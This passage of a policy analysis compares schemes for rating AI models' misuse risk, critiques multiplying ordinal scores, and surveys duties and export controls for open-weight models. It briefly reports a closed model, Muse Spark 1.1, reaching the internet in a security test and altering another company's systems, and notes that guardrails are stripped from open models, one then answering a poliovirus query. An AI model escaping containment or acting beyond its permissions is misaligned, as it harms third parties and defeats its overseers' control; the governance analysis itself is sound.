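Marginal risk is a good argument for letting the tier fall, and it is often right for a single release. Withholding a model that scores 70 gives little protection once people can download one that scores 75.

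But a similar test score doesn't make two models equally dangerous. The second might run on much cheaper computers, or be better at a part of an attack that the benchmark doesn't cover. The ratchet also lets one bad decision lower the standard for later ones. Even if a rival was wrong to release its model, that model becomes the reference, and DeepSeek would check its own next model less strictly.

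The policy contains two partial remedies. According to 程, DeepSeek would record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal contribution, but this helps only if somebody acts on the record, and the published accounts mention no limit on the cumulative contribution. The red lines are a stronger remedy because they don't depend on what rivals have published. But DeepSeek requires a red-line analysis only for models at L2 or above, so a model that the ratchet has moved into L1 can avoid it.

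The ratchet weakens the checks on L1 models but doesn't remove them. These models still have to pass the usual assessment, including the tests without guardrails, and DeepSeek says it won't go ahead with any release whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

The simplest fix would be to require a red-line analysis of every model above a fixed level of ability, whatever its tier. The committee could then use the comparison with rivals to judge how much a restriction would achieve, but the requirement to do the analysis would no longer depend on that comparison.

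### Toh and Jain's two formulas

Toh and Jain would sort all AI systems into three tiers named after their purposes. Tier 1 is for learning, and anyone may use these systems anonymously or download their weights. Tier 2 is for research and development, and its registration and monitoring requirements tighten as capability rises. Tier 3 is for the most capable systems. Only vetted organisations may use these systems, and the weights stay private.

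A regulator would rate a system from 1 to 3 on each of four axes and take the highest rating:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

- T_C is the rating for capability. Training compute gives a rough minimum, but tests for dangerous abilities should dominate the choice between Tier 2 and Tier 3.
- T_A is for autonomy, from systems that only answer prompts to ones that can acquire resources or start other agents.
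- T_D is for the domain in which people use the system, such as biological design or aviation.
- T_S is for the purpose the developer declares and the evidence that the system is safe.

This rule always assigns a tier, unlike US drug law, which leaves Kreit's hypothetical Substance X without a schedule. One high rating is enough to determine the tier, so a developer can't get a model with a high capability rating into Tier 1 by calling it educational.

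The drawback is that a high rating for purpose counts as much as one for danger. Suppose a small model helps an airline schedule its crews and gets a 1 for capability and autonomy. Toh and Jain put any system offered for operational use in aviation in Tier 3 or higher, so its weights could not be public. If the same weights were offered to students as a general study aid, they could be in Tier 1, even though someone who misused them could do the same harm in either case. Rules about where an airline may use AI are reasonable, but they should apply to the airline rather than the weights.

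Autonomy causes a similar difficulty. A system that works for long periods with delegated authority is at level 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, which pushes it towards Tier 3. Many coding agents already work this way, and anyone can make a downloaded model do the same by connecting it to the right software. A regulator who took this into account would have to put most of the capable open-weight models in Tier 3, however their developers presented them.

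The demand for evidence of safety could also restrict simple teaching models, which Toh and Jain want to keep fully open. A system whose safeguards people can remove gets the narrowest access its tier allows, or temporarily moves up a tier. Users can train the refusals out of almost any open-weight model, so a strict regulator could move even these teaching models out of Tier 1. To prevent this, Toh and Jain would need to exempt systems that could do little harm without safeguards.

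The second formula sets permitted access at the broadest level that keeps expected risk within a limit. Toh and Jain assume that controls get weaker as access broadens, so risk can grow faster than the number of users. For example, suppose a service has one million registered users and stops 90 per cent of attempted misuse. If its developer publishes the weights, the model might have ten million users, with none of their attempted misuse stopped. Successful misuse would then be 100 times as high if the same share of users attempted it.

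The formula has the right form for a decision about release, but Toh and Jain don't say how to calculate expected risk or what limit a regulator should choose. They say only that permitted access must not rise with capability, autonomy or the consequences of failure, and must not fall as the evidence of safety improves. Two regulators could both follow these rules and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

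The scheme also has a maximum capability above its three tiers. Beyond that maximum, permitted access falls to zero, so nobody, including the developer, should build or run the system. A separate proposal by the SAFE AI Foundation, the authors' organisation, would set the maximum.

Neither formula includes what people can already download. If a frontier model's weights were public, Toh and Jain's scheme would still restrict an equally capable new model as though it were the first of its kind. This avoids DeepSeek's ratchet, but some of the restrictions would protect nobody. Describing Tier 3 as "at or near the frontier" could introduce a different ratchet, because the frontier moves and a model would fall behind it without becoming any less dangerous. A regulator would do better to define the tier by fixed abilities.

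Toh and Jain accept that some developers will publish strong models regardless, and that restricting frontier models concentrates power. They argue that wide access to Tier 2 and supervised research access to Tier 3 would reduce that concentration. But the formulas have no term for benefit, so two equally risky models would get the same permitted access even if only one were of much use.

### Access as an input and as a result

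| Scheme | Access that affects the rating | Access that the rating decides | Beneficial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Risk Index | How mature and available the tool is now | None directly | Left for future versions |
| NTI's framework | None | Who may have the full model and who may use a service | A principle of fair access, but no score |
| DeepSeek's policy | Which other models people can already download | Whether the company may publish the weights | Considered, but not scored |
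| Toh and Jain's scheme | None for what is already public | How widely people may obtain the system | Outside the formulas |

The Global Risk Index uses access as an input because it is meant to direct attention, and a dangerous tool that anyone can download deserves attention sooner. Using the same scores to decide on release would be circular, since they already depend on access. NTI's framework and Toh and Jain's scheme avoid this problem because access is their output. A government could sensibly use the index to find existing tools that need attention and NTI's grid to decide who may have new ones.

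None of the four schemes copies a drug or chemical schedule. Carter and Butchello adapted checks from DNA companies, and Toh and Jain model their standards body on the IETF, which publishes the internet's technical standards. DeepSeek's use of reference models is the closest to drug law, because the DEA also judges a new drug by comparing it with known ones. But DeepSeek's comparisons would drift, because AI models get stronger every few months and known drugs such as heroin don't.

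As they stand, these schemes would do little to help a regulator rank GLM-5.3 against Mythos 5.2. The Global Risk Index and NTI's framework cover only biology tools. If a regulator applied DeepSeek's tiers to other companies' models, Mythos 5.2 would be L3 for cyberattack and GLM-5.3, judged when its weights came out, would probably be L2. That ranking would reflect potency but not the fact that anyone can download GLM-5.3. Toh and Jain's rule would probably put both in Tier 3. That would correctly restrict both before release, but the regulator still couldn't tell which needs more urgent attention now. To rank them, a regulator would have to score capability and availability side by side, as the Global Risk Index does for biology tools.

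## Combining the scores into tiers, with a worked example

A regulator who has scored a model still has to turn the scores into one tier, because a developer needs a single answer about which duties apply. The four main ways are to multiply the scores, take the highest, apply a gate before anything else, or read the tier off a grid. The choice matters because each rule ranks the same five models in a different order.

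The tiers here run from A, the strictest, to D, the lightest. The rules first combine potency and accessibility, and benefit comes in afterwards.

### The four rules

Multiplying potency by accessibility gives a product between 0 and 16. With roughly equal bands, a product of 12 or more would fall in Tier A, 8 to 11 in B, 4 to 7 in C and anything lower in D.

Under the second rule, the higher of the two scores sets the tier. A score of 4 puts the model in tier A, 3 in tier B, 2 in tier C, and 0 or 1 in tier D. Toh and Jain similarly use the highest of their four ratings.

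A gate is a test applied before any other. In US drug law, the gate is whether a drug has an accepted medical use. Here, it is whether a model's potency is at least 3, the point at which someone with basic technical training could use it to cause severe harm. Models that meet this threshold go into Tier A, and the rest are assigned tiers by their product.

Whoever designs a grid decides in advance which tier each pair of scores gets. WHO's guidance on the 1971 drug convention does this for risk and usefulness. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, use a similar table for ten uses of biological AI. They weigh capability, accessibility and consequences together, and call the tiers a heuristic, not a validated score. Protein design, for example, is "Moderate" in their table but moves to a higher tier if the user can also get DNA made.

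The grid below covers potency and accessibility.

| Potency | Access 0 | Access 1 | Access 2 | Access 3 | Access 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | C | C | B | A | A |
| 3 | C | C | C | B | B |
| 2 | D | D | C | C | C |
| 1 | D | D | D | D | D |
| 0 | D | D | D | D | D |

A model with a potency of 0 or 1 stays in Tier D even if everyone has it, because it hardly changes who could carry out an attack. A model with a potency of 4 never falls below Tier C, even if only the developer's staff can use it, because somebody could steal the weights.

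### Five cases

The scores below are illustrative. They cover only cyberattack, except for the benefit score, which covers the whole model. Some are based on evidence about earlier versions, and the potency score for GPT-6.2 Astra is little more than an informed guess.

| Case | Potency | Access | Benefit | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2, guarded | 4 | 1 | 1 | Defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software with an earlier version. Anthropic vets the organisations that use it. |
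| GPT-6.2 Astra, sold to the public | 3 | 2 | 1 | It is one of the strongest general models, but OpenAI has offered specialist models for advanced security work. Anyone can subscribe, though OpenAI can filter requests and close accounts. |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, open weights | 3 | 4 | 1 | It did well on Moonshot's hacking test, with some help. People can download it or use a copy that someone else hosts. |
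| GPT-oss 20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI | 1 | 4 | 0 | It dates from 2025, is far smaller than the others and runs on a good laptop. Many similar models are free. |
| Mythos 5.2 with its weights public | 4 | 4 | 1 | Publication would not change what the model can do, and other companies would soon host copies. |

The last case is imaginary, but a regulator needs it to set the provisional tier for Mythos's weights.

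### How the order changes

| Case | Multiply | Take the highest | Gate | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2, guarded | C (4) | A | A | C |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | C (6) | B | A | C |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | A (12) | A | A | B |
| GPT-oss 20B | C (4) | A | C | D |
| Mythos 5.2, public weights | A (16) | A | A | A |

Using each model's highest score to set its tier gives the worst result. It puts GPT-oss 20B in Tier A, the strictest tier, because the model is easy to get, and puts Astra in a lower tier. Any downloadable model that is cheap to run would end up in Tier A, even one that could do no more harm than a textbook.

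The gate avoids that mistake. However, it puts Mythos in the same tier whether it is behind Anthropic's checks or free to download, so a developer gets no credit for good safeguards. But nobody can argue a potent model into a light tier on the grounds that it has few users, which makes the gate a good rule for deciding which models need a full evaluation.

Multiplying the scores ranks the two extreme cases as most people would expect, with public Mythos first and Kimi second. But it also gives guarded Mythos (4 × 1) and GPT-oss 20B (1 × 4) the same score of 4, even though guarded Mythos could replace leading security specialists, while GPT-oss 20B runs on a laptop and explains published knowledge. The tie results from the arithmetic, since nobody judged the two equally worrying.

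The grid gives the most useful order. Public Mythos comes first, then Kimi, then guarded Mythos and Astra together, and GPT-oss 20B last. But a designer can make a grid produce any order, so a sensible result on five cases doesn't show that the cells are right.

### Scores are ranks, not amounts

A score of 4 means more potency than a score of 2, but not necessarily twice as much. The scores are ranks, like places in a race, so they give the order but not the size of the gaps. Multiplying them assumes that the gaps are known.

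The tie between guarded Mythos and GPT-oss 20B depends heavily on those gaps. Suppose each extra point of potency multiplies the harm from an attack by some fixed number, and each extra point of access multiplies the number of people who could attempt one. The table gives the total harm, in arbitrary units, for three possible sets of multipliers.

| What one extra point means | Guarded Mythos (4, 1) | GPT-oss 20B (1, 4) |
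|---|---|---|
| 10 times the harm, 10 times the people | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 100 times the harm, 10 times the people | 1 billion | 1 million |
| 10 times the harm, 100 times the people | 1 million | 1 billion |

The scores are the same in every row, but either model can be a thousand times worse than the other. Where every step is tenfold, the scores should be added rather than multiplied. Astra would then tie with both models at 5. Multiplying gives Astra a 6 and puts it ahead of them, because it favours two middling scores over one high and one low.

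Multiplying the scores causes another problem when one of them is zero. If a developer restricts a potency 4 model to its own staff, the access score is 0 and so is the product. The model then falls into Tier D with the harmless ones, and the scheme gives no reason to check how well the developer protects the weights.

A risk matrix is a table that uses this kind of scoring to turn ratings for how often something happens and how bad it would be into a priority, such as red, yellow or green. Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give very different risks the same rating, and it sometimes rates the smaller risk higher.

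*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells one of Cox's examples, in which the matrix in an American military standard ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order. The same can happen with AI models because each score covers a wide range. Suppose one model scores 3 for potency because it could do $1 million of damage per attack, and 3 for access because 10,000 people could use it. Another scores 2 for potency because it could do $900,000 of damage per attack, just below the threshold for a 3, and 3 for access because 900,000 people could use it. The second model could do 81 times as much damage in total, but its scores multiply to 6, while the first model's multiply to 9.

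Cox found that matrices do worst when more severe hazards tend to be less frequent. They can then be "worse than useless", leading to worse decisions than choosing at random. General AI models are close to this case, because developers tend to restrict access to the strongest models and publish weaker ones. Specialist biology tools may be less affected. Chan and colleagues report that the Global Risk Index found no correlation between how dangerous a tool's abilities were and how easily people could get it.

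A grid is a risk matrix, so the criticism applies to it too, but a well-built grid avoids some of the errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that a matrix's ratings match the underlying amounts only if its designer follows certain principles. The weakest requirement is that every risk in the top class should be larger than every risk in the bottom class.

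It follows that a cell in the top class can't share an edge with a cell in the bottom class. Otherwise, two risks on either side of that edge could be almost identical in one respect, while the one in the bottom class was much worse in the other. The grid above meets this condition because cells in Tiers B and C always separate A from D. The condition is necessary, but it doesn't guarantee that the grid ranks every pair correctly.

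Talbot (2018) defends risk matrices because they bring some consistency and keep decision-makers focused on the highest priorities, but accepts that they have many limits and can mislead when their users are inexperienced or have an agenda. Talbot's argument is a reasonable defence of looking up a tier in a grid, though it doesn't justify doing arithmetic with the scores.

### Estimating expected harm instead

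Multiplication works if the inputs are amounts. A rough estimate of a model's expected harm would be:

expected harm = N × s × Δp × H

N is the number of people who would try an attack, and s is the share of them who could get the model's full capability. Δp is how much the model raises each person's chance of success, and H is the harm from one success.

Suppose 1,000 people would attempt an attack. Five get past the checks on guarded Mythos, and using it raises each person's chance of success by 20 percentage points. That adds one successful attack on average, and if each success does $500 million of damage, the expected harm is $500 million. All 1,000 can use GPT-oss 20B, which raises each person's chance by 0.1 percentage points. That also adds one success on average, but a much simpler attack might do only $1 million of damage. The product of the scores was 4 in both cases, yet the expected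 harm differs by a factor of 500.

Those figures are invented. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, attempts a real estimate for biology. In its model, AI help raises the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic from 0.15 per cent to 1.0 per cent. That adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year, or roughly $100 billion of damage. Dividing those deaths by the 0.85-percentage-point rise gives an implied toll of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. A reader who disagrees with that assumption can change it and recalculate the expected deaths, which isn't possible with a product of two ranks.

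But nobody knows the inputs well, and the report treats its own estimate as highly uncertain. In the comparison of Mythos with GPT-oss 20B, N cancels out, but three inputs remain for each model. If each input could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, each model's total could be wrong by a factor of 27. In the worst case, the ratio between the models could be wrong by a factor of 729, enough to eliminate the 500-fold difference.

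Expected harm is therefore better for designing the grid than for placing each new model. A regulator could estimate it for a few typical models and correct any cells that look wrong. The cells should then stay fixed long enough for developers to plan.

The same question about combining scores arises with a method RAND published in February 2026 for assessing the risk that someone uses AI to modify viruses. According to ThinkTankWeekly's *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design* (2026), a summary that shares the report's title, the tool covers five viral functions, including host range and transmission. Its two axes are how severe a modification would be and how much technical capability someone would need to make it. It focuses particularly on the help AI gives less skilled people.

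Separate axes help the reader see whether a high risk comes from the severity of the change or from how easy it is to make. RAND proposes the tool as a basis for regulatory red lines and conditions on federal funding, so how the scores are combined matters. Multiplying impact by likelihood gives a sound measure of risk when impact is a quantity such as expected deaths and likelihood is a probability. If both were ranks, a red line based on their product would treat a catastrophic change that only a few experts could make the same as a minor one that any student could make.

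### The drug ranking that put alcohol above heroin

Drug researchers have debated whether a single score should determine a drug's class. In 2010 David Nutt, Leslie King and Lawrence Phillips published *Drug harms in the UK*, a ranking of 20 drugs, in The Lancet. Experts scored each drug on 16 criteria, nine for harm to users and seven for harm to others. Alcohol ranked as the most harmful with 72 points out of 100, followed by heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54.

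The overall score was a weighted sum:

overall harm = 0.46 × harm to users + 0.54 × harm to others

Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson, in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness* (2011), object that the two halves of the score measure different things, since harm to users is mostly scored per user and harm to others is mostly scored for the whole of society. Tobacco and GHB both scored 37 for harm to users. Britain had about 8.5 million smokers and only about 50,000 GHB users, a 170-fold difference, but this affected only the half about harm to others. Tobacco's overall score of 26 was therefore only about a third higher than GHB's 19.

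They also object to using such a ranking to set the law, even if it is accurate. A legal drug may cause more total harm than a banned one simply because more people take it, and reducing use is the main purpose of a ban. Alcohol's place at the top therefore doesn't show that governments should ban it or legalise heroin. Governments choose policies rather than which drugs people use, so the useful comparison is between two policies for the same drug.

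A cut-off can also separate two things when people can easily make one from the other. Any threshold between 27 and 54 points on the 2010 ranking would ban crack but allow powder cocaine, from which people make crack. An AI scheme would repeat this mistake if it banned copies of a model with the refusals removed but let anyone download the original.

Adding up scores also misses how the factors interact. Caulkins and colleagues point out that a substance people can't stop taking is no concern if it does no harm, and a deadly one is little concern as a drug if nobody wants to take it. Potency and accessibility interact in the same way, so multiplying their scores is at least roughly right. A grid can show the same interaction without specifying its exact size.

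Nutt replied that the ranking, though imperfect, was "good enough to be useful", and that every drug classification already reduces a drug's harms to a single point on a scale (Medical Xpress, 2011). That is a good answer to anyone who wants to avoid summaries altogether, since a law has to put each drug in some class. But it doesn't solve the problem of counting users in only one half of the score.

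A more recent American ranking has a related difficulty. Ohio State University's *US Drug Policy Does Not Align with Experts' Rankings of Drug Harms* (2026) found that experts' ratings of harm were only weakly linked to the legal schedules. Heroin was the only Schedule I drug among the five rated most harmful, while four of the five rated least harmful were in Schedule I. However, the ratings counted legal consequences as a harm, and these ranked relatively high. Because the law itself causes those consequences, a strict schedule can raise a drug's harm rating, which then seems to justify the schedule.

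The recorded harm from an AI model already reflects how available the model is. Suppose investigators link 200 break-ins in a year to Kimi and two to Mythos, which is guarded. Kimi looks 100 times as dangerous. But if 100,000 people could use Kimi's full capability and only 100 could use Mythos's, the rate is two break-ins per 1,000 users for Kimi and 20 for Mythos. A regulator who based the potency score on the number of break-ins would count access twice and mistake the effect of Mythos's safeguards for low potency. Incident counts are useful for checking whether a tier is working, but not for scoring potency.

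Caulkins and colleagues would replace the single ranking with a table that has one column for each type of harm. Each substance would get at least two rows, one for present law and one for the proposed change. The worked example follows this idea and gives Mythos two rows, because a single score would not show what publication would change.

### Where benefit enters

Subtracting the benefit score from the product, or dividing the product by it, would again treat ranks as amounts. It would also let a model's usefulness offset its danger on paper without making anyone safer. Using benefit as a gate would have the same fault as the accepted medical use test in US drug law, which puts a harmless drug without an approved use in the same schedule as heroin.

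A better approach is to assign the tier from the grid first, then make it less strict in a few cases where the model is beneficial. In the 1971 convention's grid, usefulness changes the class only for drugs in the middle row of risk. An AI scheme could use benefit in a similar way, with two limits.

The first limit is that a benefit score counts only if it is 2 and the model has public weights. The scale measures what people would lose if the developer guarded the model, so it doesn't measure how strictly to treat a service. A score of 2 would move the model from B to C or from C to D. Suppose clinics without internet access rely on a downloadable medical model with a potency of 2 for biological harm. The grid puts it in C, and its benefit score of 2 moves it to D. Kimi's benefit score of 1 leaves it in B.

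The second limit is that benefit never moves a model out of Tier A, because those models could cause the worst harm, many people can get them, and nobody can undo the release. If people badly need such a model, the developer can offer them supervised access instead of the weights. Supervised access is one way to fill the cells that the 1971 grid leaves empty.

A developer has more to gain from a benefit score of 2 than from a 1, so someone else should confirm a score of 2. The record should also show that the tier was C before benefit and D afterwards. Otherwise, nobody will know to restore the stricter tier when a good substitute appears.

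### What one wrong point does

Scores will often be wrong by a point. Across the five cases, there are 15 ways to change a potency or access score by one point while keeping it between 0 and 4. The table shows how many of these changes move a model to another tier.

| Rule | Changes that move the tier | Largest move |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply | 11 of 15 | One tier |
| Take the highest | 5 of 15 | One tier |
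| Gate | 5 of 15 | Two tiers |
| Grid | 7 of 15 | One tier |

Multiplying the scores gives the least stable tiers. Raising or lowering guarded Mythos's access score by one point moves it up to B or down to D. Taking the highest score changes tiers less often, but mainly because it puts nearly every model in Tier A. The gate is stable only for models that stay above its threshold. Lowering Astra's potency from 3 to 2 drops it from A to C. Models below the threshold are sorted by the product of their scores, so any one-point change to GPT-oss 20B's scores moves it to another tier.

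Neighbouring cells in this grid never differ by more than one tier, so a one-point error in one score can't move a model by more than one tier. Two such errors can move it by two tiers. For example, Astra would go from C to A if its correct scores were 4 for potency and 3 for access.

That second error can happen because a service's safeguards can change while the model's name stays the same. Marshall and colleagues retested four models within weeks. On the biology prompts that models should refuse, GPT-5.5's refusal rate fell from 67.2 to 52.3 per cent and Grok 4.20's fell from 80.2 to 68.0 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at about 95 per cent. An access score based on the May results could have been too low by July.

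A high average refusal rate can also hide gaps. The four models that refused most often still answered up to 83 per cent of the prompts on one dangerous topic, which the researchers don't name for safety reasons. One gap like that could raise a model's access score by a point, even if its overall refusal rate is above 90 per cent.

When a score is in doubt, the safest approach is to run the grid twice, once with the best estimate and once with the less favourable score. If the tier changes, the regulator knows which score to retest; otherwise, more testing can wait. For Kimi that score is potency, since a 4 would put it in tier A and a 2 would put it in tier C, while lowering its access score to 3 would not change its tier. For guarded Mythos it is access, so a regulator would learn more from attacking Anthropic's safeguards and checking its vetting than from testing the model's hacking ability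 again.

### The recommended rule

The grid is the best of the four rules, with parts of the others around it:

1. Use potency as a gate for testing. Any model that might score 3 or more in some domain gets a full evaluation, but not automatically the strictest tier.
2. Score access as it would be after the decision. For a guarded model, score the service and the weights separately.
3. Read a tier off the grid for each kind of harm.
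4. For public weights, take the strictest of those tiers, because a download includes every ability. A service can have a different tier for each domain if its safeguards differ.
5. Lighten the tier by one step if public weights have a confirmed benefit score of 2, except in Tier A.
6. Publish the scores and reasons with the tier, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

The fourth step can take the highest tier because the tiers for different harms all use the same classes. Taking the highest score within a domain doesn't work, because a high potency score and a high access score mean different things.

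On the illustrative scores, this rule puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in Tier B and the guarded Mythos service in Tier C for cyberattack. Kimi therefore needs more urgent attention today, although a leak of Mythos's weights would be worse, because they would be in Tier A. This ranking depends on the judgement that potency 4 with access 1 belongs in Tier C. A regulator who thought that even a few people misusing such a model could do enormous damage could move that cell to Tier B, putting guarded Mythos level with Kimi. The cell for potency 4 with access 0 could stay in Tier C without breaking the one-tier limit.

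## Attaching duties to a tier and changing it later

Putting Kimi K3.1 Pro in Tier B has no effect until the tier imposes duties on someone. Chemical schedules require declarations, inspections and limits on trade. A regulator of AI models can choose from a similar range of duties, but many of them stop working once a developer publishes the weights.

### Which duties survive publication

NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 report, sets out the main restrictions the US government could impose. The government could prohibit wide distribution of weights, control their export, license the firms that receive them or limit access to hosted services. Under structured access, one user might only be allowed to send questions, while another could also fine-tune the model. Lighter duties, such as notice and testing, can apply to many more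 models.

| Duty | Effect once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Notify the regulator before release | Too late for this model, though it still works for the next one |
| Test for dangerous abilities | Anyone can still test, but a bad result can't stop the release |
| Report serious incidents | Hosting companies can report what they see, but nobody sees private copies |
| Filter requests, keep logs and close accounts | Works only on hosted copies |
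| Vet users | Works only on hosted copies, and a rejected applicant can download the model |
| Secure the weights against theft | Nothing is left to protect |
| Keep the weights private | Too late |
| Stop websites and cloud companies from distributing or running the model | Works where the law reaches them |
| Restrict computing power | Works against users who need a lot of it |
| Punish misuse | Works if investigators can identify the user |

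Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, points out that a developer can't revoke a download, limit how fast a model runs on someone else's hardware or train the safeguards back into a copy it doesn't control. The remaining duties therefore fall mostly on others, such as hosts, cloud companies and users.

### Duties for the four tiers

Public weights always score at least 3 for access, so on the recommended grid their tier depends on potency alone. Before any adjustment for benefit, a potency of 4 puts them in Tier A, 3 in B, 2 in C and anything lower in D. A developer can therefore work out which rules would apply to its weights long before it decides how to release them.

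One possible set of duties would be:

| Tier | Guarded service | Weights not yet published | Weights already public |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Publish the scores | Publish after giving notice | No special duties |
| C | Maintain the safeguards behind the access score, and report incidents | Publish after independent tests | Hosts act on reports of misuse |
| B | Also let outsiders attack the safeguards regularly | Release in stages | Hosts filter requests and keep logs |
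| A | Suspend access until stronger checks lower the score | Keep private and secure against theft | Nobody may distribute the model or host it for the public |

Guarded Mythos 5.2 is in Tier C only because Anthropic vets its users, so the vetting has to be a condition of the tier. Fable 5.2, with an access score of 2, is in Tier B, so outsiders should keep testing its safeguards.

### How current rules treat open weights

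The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its reach. The Act presumes a wide reach once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Wider access can therefore bring more duties. But nobody has to register to download weights, so this count could miss most of an open model's users.

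Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer loses this exemption and must test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also demand that a developer withdraw or recall a model. A developer that hosts its model could comply within hours, but one that has published its model could do little more than take down its own copy.

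The code of practice that accompanies the Act is looser on one point, because developers who sign it don't have to secure the weights of a model weaker than one already free to download. Like DeepSeek's policy, it loosens further with each stronger open release, which exempts more models from the duty.

The United States began a voluntary review of leading models after an executive order in early June 2026. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the order gives the government a first look at "covered models", and a classified threshold determines which models are covered. Developers therefore can't look up the threshold the way they could look up a chemical in a schedule. In August, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described reports that American companies' open-weight models were exempt. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October,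 when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed its coverage among the things outsiders didn't know.

American export controls have also exempted open weights. A category created in January 2025 covered only the weights of the most powerful closed models, and the government stopped enforcing it that May. Tech Policy Press says open weights were exempt because weights can't be contained once they are published.

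The Commerce Department used export law against two guarded models. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). It is still legally unsettled whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog.

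China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Other open-source exports would need only a simplified licence. The draft is consistent with *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026), which found that China's leaders promote openness and control together and had not decided how to balance them.

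Apart from the EU's thresholds, most of these rules get lighter as access widens. Under US drug law, by contrast, the DEA treats wide availability as a reason for stricter control. It makes sense not to require a licence for something that everyone already has, but if an exemption also covers weights that are still private, a developer can avoid the rules by promising to publish.

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) gives the example of a security test in which Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, so that anyone could download it. If the reports about the government's risk review are right, 1.2 would be the version released without it.

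### The reasons for going easy on open weights

The first objection to stricter rules in the United States is that they may violate the First Amendment. Some courts have treated source code as speech, and several groups told NTIA that model weights deserve the same protection. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the question unsettled but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections.

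Such protections could change the scheme a good deal. When American states licensed films, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and submit to prompt review by a judge. If courts applied the same rules to model weights, a regulator would have to show that a model was dangerous instead of waiting for the developer to prove it safe.

Competition with China is the reason American officials stress most. In August 2025 the White House official Michael Kratsios wrote that the country needed to offer the best open models for others to build on (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models had under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024. By 2026 they had about 61 per cent of usage among the top models, according to Lawfare. People use OpenRouter partly to find cheap models, so this overstates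 China's share of all AI use, but the shift is large.

Restricting only American models would probably speed up that shift. This objection applies much less to testing every capable model sold in the country, wherever it comes from. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes mandatory safety tests of this kind.

The remaining reason is enforceability. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control*, observes that export controls have worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods. An article on Just Security predicts that controls on open models will be porous too, and proposes matching the mode of release to each model's risk instead. A hazard tier does something close to this, but it works only if somebody assigns it before the release.

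### Where controls can still work

MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models but wants them to undergo the same reviews as closed ones. Critics reply that testing an open model's guardrails is pointless because users can remove them, sometimes within minutes. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese model whose guardrails had been removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and got an answer.

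MacCarthy responds that people can also remove a closed model's safeguards, by fine-tuning it or by training another model on its answers. This understates the difference between open and closed models, since a closed model's developer can watch for both and close accounts. A better response is that testers can remove the safeguards before a review, and the regulator can refuse publication if the result is bad.

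A review with that power needs a way to enforce a refusal. MacCarthy points out that most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face and run large models on computers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that US law can reach all of these companies. A ban would drive a dangerous model underground, where ordinary companies wouldn't want to use it.

The ban would therefore work best on the people least likely to misuse the model. A determined attacker could still get a copy privately and run it abroad. A well-enforced ban might lower a public model's access score from 4 to 3. Both scores lead to the same tier on the grid, so a ban could reduce casual misuse without justifying lighter duties.

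MacCarthy sees foreign companies and data centres as the main gap and looks to cooperation with China to close it. Making safety tests a condition of selling in the United States would give Chinese developers a reason to take part. The government loses that leverage by leaving open models out of its review.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work if applied at the right chokepoints. By that standard, the best time to act is just before publication, when one company still holds every copy. Hosting sites and cloud companies are weaker chokepoints because users can bypass them.

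Governments could also restrict access to computing power. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) traces the rule to concern about chips being diverted to China, so misuse of open models was not the main target. A rule like this still affects what a company can do with weights it has already downloaded, but it would do little against a criminal who rents eight processors for an afternoon.

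### Why a mistaken release is permanent

Regulators can correct a drug's schedule if it proves too lenient. In October 2014 the DEA tightened controls on painkillers that combine hydrocodone with another drug, moving them from Schedule III to Schedule II. Over the next year, American pharmacies dispensed about 22 per cent fewer prescriptions for them. The tablets already in people's homes ran out or expired.

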